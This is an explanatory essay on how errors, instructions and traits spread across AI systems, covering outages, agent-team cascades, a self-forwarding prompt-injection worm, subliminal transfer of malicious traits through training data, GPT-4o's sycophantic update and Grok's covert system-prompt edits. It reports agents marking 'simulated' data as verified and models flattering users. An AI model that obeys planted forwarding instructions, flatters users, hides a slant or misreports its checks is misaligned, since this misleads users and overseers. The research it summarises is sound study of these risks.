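In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365 had an outage and the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop within two days of each other. The following Monday, some JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts and United Airlines briefly delayed departures. Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures around the same time. Many people suspected a connection. The outages could have been linked or coincidental, or the rush to repair software could have caused them all.

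There is little sign that the November failures were linked. Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the companies and the FAA gave separate explanations, and that no evidence pointed to AI-assisted hacking. Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks, and United cited an unspecified technology problem. The pattern also looks nothing like CrowdStrike's. The November failures were spread over several days, while in the CrowdStrike outage machines running the same program failed within the same 78 minutes and others did not.

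Coincidence is more plausible than it may seem. Downdetector, which collects reports of faults, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. If major outages occur independently at that typical rate, about 11% of weeks, or roughly six a year, will have three or more. A simple count ignores how severe each outage was, and a nationwide ground stop is rare. Attention also played a part, since a short delay at United would hardly have made national news a month earlier.

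Companies may be rushing out fixes at the same time because AI models now find security flaws very quickly, including some in code that is decades old. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said this was forcing the company to deploy fixes "instantaneously", without the careful testing of the past. Fixes that once waited for a Sunday night now go out in the middle of the week, when a mistake affects more people. That might help explain why there were more complaints than usual but fewer major outages. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) notes that experts told the Washington Sun that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused most of the failures.

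The two best-documented cases do not fit this explanation well. The defect at Microsoft dated from July, and the FAA's contractor was replacing old network equipment, not repairing a security flaw. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and nothing to do with writing code with AI.

Unlike a faulty file, which makes systems fail at the same moment, a rush to patch would raise the chance of failure at many institutions for as long as it lasted, and the failures would still be scattered at random. Detecting it therefore requires counting outages over several months rather than looking for connections within one week. The count for the 30 days to mid-November was below normal, which is some evidence against a large effect so far. The timing in that week was probably a coincidence, though hurried repairs may have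 contributed to individual failures whose causes remain unclear.

### When sharing is the better choice

The best argument for a shared model is that it may be wrong less often. Suppose ten hospitals could either share one excellent model that misreads 1% of the types of scan, or use ten different models that each misread 3%, independently. Across 100 types of scan, the shared model would produce ten errors, one at each hospital, and the separate models would produce thirty. But the shared model would misread the same type of scan at all ten hospitals, which would almost never happen with separate models.

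If each misread scan harms one patient, a more accurate shared model is clearly better than a variety of less accurate ones. Variety is worth the lost accuracy only when harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous errors, as when ten banks misjudge the same kind of loan and all have to sell at once. Even then, a low correlation between errors is not enough. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that making errors less correlated does not necessarily make them coincide less often. Two independent models that are each wrong on 40% of questions are both wrong on 16%, while two identical models that are wrong on 10% are both wrong on only that 10%.

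A shared system also allows a single repair to reach everyone, provided the broken machines can still receive it. Within minutes of testing the old file, Cloudflare had sent it through the same channel that delivered the bad one and restored most of its traffic. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in a little over an hour, but many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to download the fix, and staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's software was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

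Somebody also has to notice the error, and a wrong reading of a scan is less obvious than a crash. Conflicting readings from different models can prompt a doctor to look again, but hospitals that share a model get matching readings, which looks like confirmation. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites a finding by Afrin and Shihab that evaluators' scores cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. The hospitals would need some other check, such as having a doctor read a random sample of scans before seeing the model's answer.

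## How errors and instructions pass from one AI system to another

An error can spread by contagion between hospitals that use different models. If one hospital's model misreads a scan and writes a false finding into the patient's record, a model at the next hospital may read the record and treat the finding as established. A common safeguard is to have one AI system check another's work, but a checker that relies on the same record will probably repeat the error.

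### When a fault spreads and when it dies out

A fault spreads or dies out depending on how many other systems each faulty system affects. Epidemiologists call this number *R*:

*R* = number of contacts × chance that each contact passes the fault on

Suppose an AI system with a false entry in its memory sends messages to ten others, and each has a 5% chance of accepting the entry. The first system then misleads 0.5 others on average, so *R* is 0.5. If each misled system also messages ten others, the next round adds an average of 0.25, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − *R*) = 2 systems. The same sum gave the total fall in prices when the ten funds kept selling.

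With twenty contacts, *R* is 1, which is the threshold. Each faulty system then produces one more on average, and the formula no longer gives a limit on the total. Above the threshold, a fault can keep spreading until no systems are left to mislead. But even with thirty contacts, where *R* is 1.5, about 40% of faults that start in a single system die out by chance. A few faults dying out is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

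Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted this threshold to teams of AI agents that work in rounds. In their model an error grows at first if

β × ρ > δ,

where β is the chance per round that one agent's message leads another to adopt the error, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops it. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how densely the team is connected, and equals the number of contacts if every agent hears from the same number of others. An agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average and can pass it on in each, so βρ/δ plays the part of *R*. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real teams, δ came out between 0 and 2.5%. The agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had adopted it.

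An error can still spread through a whole small team when *R* is below the threshold. In a one-way chain, each agent has only one contact, so *R* cannot exceed 1. But if each link passes an error on 92% of the time, the rate Xie and colleagues fitted for chains, the error would reach 12.5 agents on average before it died out, and many chains have fewer agents than that.

### How sensible choices add up to a wrong answer

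The threshold treats agents as passive carriers. Agents that reason well can also spread an error if they see one another's conclusions without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar result the same year. In an information cascade, a person does best to copy the choices they have seen others make, whatever their own information suggests.

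Suppose AI agents decide one after another whether a document is genuine. Each agent has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier agents' choices, but not their evidence. If an agent is undecided, it follows its own evidence.

1. Agent 1 has nothing else to go on, so it follows its own evidence.
2. Agent 2 can work out what agent 1's evidence was. If its own evidence agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two cancel out and it follows its own.
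3. If agents 1 and 2 made the same choice, agent 3 copies them even when its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Agent 4 learns nothing from agent 3's choice, so it copies too, as does everyone after it.
4. If agents 1 and 2 disagreed, their evidence cancels out, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1 was.

Both agents in a pair are right 49% of the time (0.7²) and wrong 9% of the time (0.3²). In the other 42% of cases they disagree and the process starts again. The chance of settling on the wrong answer is therefore

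0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%.

If the agents shared their evidence and took the majority view, the errors would nearly disappear in a large group.

| Number of agents | Last agent is wrong, seeing only choices | Majority is wrong, with all evidence pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 101 | 15.5% | less than 0.01% |

When agents see only each other's choices, those after the first few add almost nothing. The result also depends on how agents break ties. In the 1992 model, an undecided agent flips a coin, which hides its evidence from the others and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7%.

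A slightly better first agent can make the group worse. If everyone knows that agent 1 is 71% reliable and the others are 70% reliable, every later agent should copy agent 1 whenever their evidence conflicts. The whole sequence then depends on one piece of evidence and is wrong 29% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, guarded against this by voting in reverse order of seniority. By the same logic, the strongest model in a team of AI agents should answer last.

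Wrong cascades are also easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) proved that a long sequence of agents can escape them if agents occasionally ignore the others and act on their own evidence. Under the paper's formula, if each agent's evidence is 70% reliable, roughly the first two dozen agents judge alone. The thousandth agent needs to do so only about 2.4% of the time, and its chance of error is about 0.7%.

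### Whether AI agents follow the crowd

Real agents may copy more or less than this theory assumes. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much they copy by repeating the 2006 Music Lab experiment with AI agents. In the original, people chose which songs by unknown bands to download, and some could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. In the new version, agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and recommended any they liked.

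Hashemi and colleagues tested how agents running on 13 models recommended songs. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently, while 16 separate groups of 720 agents saw a running count of their own group's recommendations. Seeing the counts shifted every model's choices away from those its agents made independently. The average shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when songs were in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular songs were listed first. With the most popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to the independent agents did, for all 13 models.

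People's choices drifted back towards the songs with more independent appeal in 15 of the 16 human groups. The AI groups did not consistently correct themselves. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. Today's best models may therefore resist the crowd even better, but greater resistance did not guarantee that a group would correct itself.

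The comparison with people is rough, because the people heard music and the agents read lyrics. Preferences among songs also can't be right or wrong, so the experiment measures conformity, not error. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. Its researchers repeated an earlier study that had told each agent how many others chose each answer, but replaced the tally with a round-table discussion. Herding fell sharply and in some set-ups vanished. They think a bare tally reveals the experiment's purpose to the model. This objection applies to the song experiment too, since its agents also saw counts. But many real systems also display counts, such as download figures and star ratings, so herding could matter even if it is weaker in conversation.

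*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents running on the same model can also reach a false consensus without copying one another. Asking every agent for its answer before any discussion keeps them from conforming to each other's answers, but it doesn't remove the errors they share.

### Errors in teams of agents

In many teams of AI agents, each agent builds on another's output. Information can lose accuracy as it passes between them, even when nothing is deliberately distorted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists network effects among seven sources of risk from interacting AI systems. It describes a small experiment in which news articles gradually lost factual accuracy as language models repeatedly rewrote them.

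In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks that included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every set-up the same total reasoning budget.

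| Structure | "Error amplification" in the logs | Tasks completed | Failures compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, answers joined at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| A coordinator plus some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| A coordinator that reviews all work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

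The 17.2 figure is an estimate, from execution logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not measure how errors spread between agents, because agents in the independent teams never saw one another's work, and the final step joined their answers without comparing them. Actual failures rose by only 18%. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, amplification on its own did not significantly predict performance.

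Agents with a coordinator left out facts they needed at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents, because the coordinator caught many omissions. But where workers could also message one another directly, numerical errors rose to 26.4%, compared with 21% to 24% for single agents, because rounding errors passed between them. Across the teams with some form of checking, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. The teams still completed no more tasks overall, probably because coordination used up reasoning that the work itself needed. A coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research different parts separately. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

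Xie and colleagues planted one false statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in a single agent's instructions and counted how many other agents came to rely on it. They tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, the error reached every agent, even in teams where some agents were assigned to review the work.

Errors spread much further when they started in a supervisor agent than when they started in one of its workers. In a team built with the LangGraph framework, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of the team. With another framework, CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

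The test was hard for the reviewers because the false notice was plausible and came from an agent's own instructions. A reviewer with no access to the data source had little reason to doubt it. Xie and colleagues also found that correcting an error at the sixth step left about four times as much contaminated work as correcting it at the second. Any delay gives agents longer to build on an error, so this finding is a good reason to check early but does not show that agents resist correction more as time passes.

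### When a second agent's check helps

Reviewers sometimes have the evidence they need and fail to use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, or 72%, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

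The agents noticed that something was wrong in 31% of runs, but they never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next step and kept the belief that had caused the problem. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch errors and go on to succeed. A language model also classified the runs, and no human checked its consistency. Even so, the agents in these runs usually did not fail for lack of information.

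Agents can check their own work and still leave errors in it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time, but many errors survived. When a check exposed an error, the agents repaired it only 49% of the time.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters in a chain. Suppose each agent introduces a new error 5% of the time, and checks remove a fraction *c* of the errors it inherits. If *x* is the chance that the work reaching an agent is wrong, the chance that its output is wrong is

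0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − *c*) × *x*.

| Inherited errors removed at each step | Chance that the tenth agent's output is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 8% |
| All | 5% |

If agents detect 60% of inherited errors but repair only half of those, they remove 30%, and the final chance of error is 15% instead of 8%. Even perfect checks leave a 5% chance of error, because the last agent can add its own mistakes after checking. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) makes this point more generally and warns that such results assume independent failures. If the checker runs on the same model as the worker, *c* may be high for careless slips and close to zero for errors that both make.

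*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that when a check happens matters more than which tool performs it, because errors become harder to detect as agents rework them. For example, a wrong sales figure is easy to check beside its source. Once one agent has turned it into a growth rate and another has turned that into a recommendation, the text no longer contains a figure to compare with the source.

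In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models that reviewed finished code did barely better than chance. But telling an agent once which tests its code had failed helped as much as about three rounds of insisting that the work was wrong. A failed test gives the agent a fact from outside the conversation, which an instruction to look again does not.

A check by another agent therefore helps most when the checker has different evidence, such as a test result or the original document, and when someone makes sure the error is fixed. A reviewer that reads only the worker's summary is in the position of agent 3 in an information cascade. Xie and colleagues tried this approach with software that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with a record of confirmed facts, and sends contradictions back to the agent that made them. It kept the error out of the final result in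 at least 89% of runs.

### Instructions that spread themselves

An AI agent receives its instructions as text, and it also reads emails, web pages and messages from other agents as text, so it can mistake part of what it reads for an instruction. If that instruction is to pass the same text on, the text can spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with AI email assistants in a laboratory.

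The same threshold of *R* = 1 applies. If an assistant can read messages but not send them, its *R* is zero however readily it follows instructions. An assistant that can write to a whole address book may exceed the threshold even if very few recipients follow the instruction. With 500 contacts, *R* reaches 1 when each contact has a 0.2% chance of following it.

Fact-checking does little to stop this kind of spread, because an order to forward a message is neither true nor false. The receiving agent needs to check whether the sender had the authority to give the order. A second agent that reads the text to check it may also follow the order. The studies of ordinary teams provide little evidence about how far such an instruction could spread in practice. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system.

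### Traits that pass through training data

Errors and instructions in messages affect a system while it reads them, and training can make the change permanent. Developers often train one model on text written by another because such text is cheap and plentiful, and they usually filter it first. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this text can pass a trait from one model to the other even when it has nothing to do with the trait.

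Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that earlier training had made malicious, the copy sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

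The effect depends on the two models being related. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model's behaviour comes from billions of adjustable values. A preference for owls is a small shift in many of these values at once, and that shift also slightly changes the numbers the model writes. When a copy with the same starting values is trained to imitate those numbers, its own values shift in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one small enough step of such training cannot move the copy away from the original, whatever the text is about. In a model with different starting values, training on the same numbers produces different shifts, which do not carry the trait.

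When one model passes a trait to another through training data, checking the data is almost useless. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the text, and the models failed. A developer would do better to record which model wrote the data and to test how the new model behaves. It also helps if the new model has a different base model from the one that wrote the data.

### Models that learn from their predecessors

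Small losses can build up when each generation of models learns from the one before, a process called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

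Rare facts disappear first when models learn from other models' output. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of texts, and each model learns from 100 texts written by the previous one. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing, no later model can learn it from its predecessor, and the two will agree when compared.

The experiment mostly replaced the old data at each step, which developers have no need to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that keeping the original data and adding the new text to it can prevent the collapse. They proved this for a simple statistical model, linear regression. When new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. When the data accumulate, the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n*² of the first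 generation's error:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64.

The error never exceeds 1.64 times its first value, however many generations follow. Experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept just 10% of the original data.

The reply is convincing if a developer has kept a clean archive. The original texts then provide a check from outside the chain of copies, as the failed test or the source document does in an agent team. A developer that gathers fresh text from the web has a harder task because it must first work out which pages people wrote.

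## How one provider's change can alter what many people believe

People learn from the text that AI systems write, much as one model learns from another's output. If enough of them consult the same few systems, a change to one system might alter what a large part of the public believes. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Many judgements now pass through a few AI systems.
2. A change by one team can alter a system's answers everywhere.
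3. People and institutions partly defer to those answers.
4. Independent checks are too few, or too similar, to correct the result.

If all four are true, one provider can change what many people believe, even by accident. But each premise is a matter of degree, and the degrees multiply. Suppose half of the people with a question take it to one provider, a wrong answer moves them a fifth of the way towards believing it, and other sources undo half of that. People with the question then move 5% of the way on average (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). That hardly matters for most questions, but it might matter in a close vote.

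### How concentrated AI answers are

By late September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google said its AI Overviews reach over 2.5 billion people a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. These summaries appear above Google's search results, so people can see them without choosing to use an AI system.

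Companies' own user counts can be too high. In May, Google announced 900 million monthly users for its chatbot, Gemini, while the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

Web traffic gives a rough measure of concentration. In October 2026, ChatGPT received 56.6% of visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Economists often turn such shares into an equivalent number of equal competitors by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares:

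1 / (0.566² + 0.247² + 0.117² + …) ≈ 2.5.

In June 2025 the same calculation would have given fewer than two, because ChatGPT alone had about 76% of visits to generative AI sites, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). The market has become less concentrated since then, but it is still about as concentrated as one with two or three equal firms. Web visits don't include the use of mobile apps or of other companies' products that run on the same models.

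Visits do not measure judgements, however. A few systems clearly dominate AI answers, but it is much less clear what share of all judgements depends on them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of messages and found that about half asked for information or advice. Most of the rest asked the model to produce something, such as an email. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) notes that the company has not explained the comparison. People also rely on newspapers, doctors and friends.

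### How OpenAI made ChatGPT flatter its users

A provider can change a model's answers by training it further or by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Either change can reach every user of a chatbot within hours, because they all use copies the provider runs.

OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. Sycophantic here means that its answers pleased people at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

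The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, automated test results generally looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the trial over the testers. None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. Users' approval had helped shape the model and then helped decide whether to release it, and a trial based on approval is poorly suited to catching flattery.

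OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring use and feedback could see something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flattering model for up to five days. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

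### How new instructions changed Grok's public answers

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee edited its system prompt. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and a streaming service. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised any such killings.

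Users noticed at once because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about white farmers. The replies kept making nearly identical points, which convinced her that somebody had written those points into the system. The episode lasted "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised.

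Grok usually called the claim controversial, and in one reply it mentioned that South African courts had described the idea as "imagined". The edit therefore changed Grok's topics more than its conclusions. Even so, a reader who keeps seeing a baseless claim described as debated may conclude that it has some truth.

xAI published the system prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to change it without review. Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update brought back a set of old instructions. They told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok picked up the hostility in the posts around it, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff saw the problem the next morning and later traced it to those lines by experimenting with the instructions. The update was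 live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025)).

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Over the previous weekend, the company had also told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Experts she interviewed thought that Grok's training on posts from X had probably contributed too.

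A change in February 2025 is more worrying because it was harder to notice. An xAI employee had added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Ordinary answers left those sources out, so a reader could not have spotted the change from them. Users found the instruction by asking Grok to show its reasoning, and xAI removed it when they complained.

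We know about all of these changes because somebody noticed them, so the fact that they lasted only a short time is little evidence of how long a subtle slant would last. Ordinary product updates also have wide effects that few people see. The marketing agency Salience (2026) reports that after a ChatGPT update on 7 May 2026, the share of visitors from AI services who landed on a website's homepage rose from about 25% to nearly 60% in three weeks. The websites' owners had done nothing to cause the increase.

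### How far people defer to the answers

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested whether AI can change political opinions. The experiments included nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 issues. An average conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of methods moved it by 15.9 points. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

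The experiments also showed that a provider's choices can make a model much more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing only its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little by comparison. The most persuasive method was to fill the conversation with facts and figures, but the methods that persuaded more also produced more false claims.

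These models were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to everyday use. They asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted towards it. Many did not notice the assistant's slant.

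Professionals can defer to AI even more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge of the final reading may therefore get less protection from AI errors than it expects. However, the sample was small, and radiologists may take less care in a study than they would with a patient.

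A chatbot can shift what many people believe even if each of them only partly accepts what it says. People usually discount advice, so there is good reason to doubt that they will simply adopt a chatbot's answer. In a common experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and may then revise their own. Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, found that people on average move about two-fifths of the way towards the advice. If a million people each move that far towards the same wrong number, their average also moves two-fifths of the way towards it.

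Outside the laboratory, changing what people see may affect their opinions less. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in order of time. Over three months around the 2020 US election, these users saw quite different content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta, which owns both networks, had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during part of the experiment, so the comparison group's feed was not the usual one. Unlike a feed, a chatbot directly answers a question that the person wanted to settle, which probably makes people more likely to defer to it. Even so, the laboratory results almost certainly overstate how much one update would change the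 opinions of a whole country.

### Whether independent checks would correct the error

Someone who doubts an answer can ask another AI system, ask another person or look at the evidence. These checks work less well if AI has already made the other sources more alike.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked nearly 300 people to each write a very short story and let some of them request ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by people who could get up to five ideas as about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than stories by people who had no access to AI ideas. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. As with the firms that share a hiring algorithm, each person benefited from the tool while the group's work became less varied.

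Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found the same pattern in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with others, and nine people independently called their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Changing provider may not restore the variety. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models from many companies for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all 1,250 answers fell into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

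The effect can depend on how people use AI. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024), more than 800 people saw a mixture of ideas from ChatGPT and earlier participants before writing their own. In groups that saw many AI ideas, people's ideas became more varied. This may be because participants saw AI ideas as examples alongside human ones and could not ask the model to come up with ideas for them.

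Similar metaphors and toys are also weak evidence of similar beliefs. Agreement on a factual question is good if the answer is right, but it is a problem when sources make the same mistakes, as models from different companies often do. Kohli's nine models provided only about as much information as two independent judges because their errors were correlated.

But correlated errors are less of a problem when one provider changes its own model. The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering but did not change Gemini or Claude, so anyone who put the same question to one of those would have received an answer unaffected by the update. This protection fails if the altered answers reach the other systems. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI found in July 2025 that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname and sometimes answered with the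 "MechaHitler" meme, which began as a joke about the older model's fault.

Users and journalists also proved to be a good check on the companies, exposing the changes to Grok in February and May. It helped that Grok's answers on X were public, so anyone could compare replies and see the same South African talking points under unrelated questions. ChatGPT's conversations are private, which may be one reason the GPT-4o problem lasted for days and the Grok problems for hours, although three incidents are too few to establish a pattern.

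The claim that independent checks are too few or too similar is therefore the weakest part of the argument as it stands. It is false for errors that are strange, public and confined to one provider, but more plausible for errors that are subtle, private or common to several models.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The four-premise argument treats influence as flowing one way, from a provider to the public. The philosopher Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, proposes a more ambitious argument in which people are also part of the machinery:

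1. AI continues to improve until there are "hyperintelligent" systems. These are either superintelligent, and so better than people at everything, or "savants", with extreme abilities and serious defects.
2. At least one such system becomes a "global brain". It has an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines. Its parts adapt to one another, so the whole can behave in ways that nobody planned.
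3. People become "dynamical nodes" in it, which means that they both send it information and change in response to what it sends back.
4. If all of this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider is unsure whether a global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue. She thinks language models already qualify as savants and that many people are already nodes. Using a phone and a social network is enough to join, without a brain implant. She does not claim that such a system would be conscious.

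Her account of people as nodes describes the GPT-4o incident better than an argument in which influence runs only from the provider to users. Users rated the model's answers, OpenAI used the ratings in training, and the new model gave users more of the agreement that some of them had rated highly. Similar feedback can destabilise a market, where it works through prices instead of approval.

Schneider also raises what she and Kyle Kilian call the "megasystem control problem". Companies test their own products, but nobody has the authority or information to control what happens when many firms' products interact. She compares testing a single chatbot to studying one bird to explain a flock. On this view, an influence on public belief does not have to start with any one provider's decision, and reversing one company's update may not remove it.

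Users often cannot tell where the system they are consulting begins and ends, because two apps may use the same model and one service may pass a question to several others. They may think they have two opinions when they have one. Schneider adds that these users cannot properly assess how reliable their sources are, and that even experts may lack the information to do so.

The argument is less persuasive as evidence that a global brain is coming. Her definition covers both systems that pursue their own goals and "leashed in" systems that an organisation controls. Google's collection of services might soon meet the second description without any dramatic change. She also suggests that governments may run secret "shadow megasystems", which makes it hard to say what would count against her second premise. Her main example of unplanned behaviour among interacting AI systems is an OpenAI experiment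 in which teams playing hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects. Hoarding helped them win, which the game rewarded, so the result is very different from power-seeking on the open internet.

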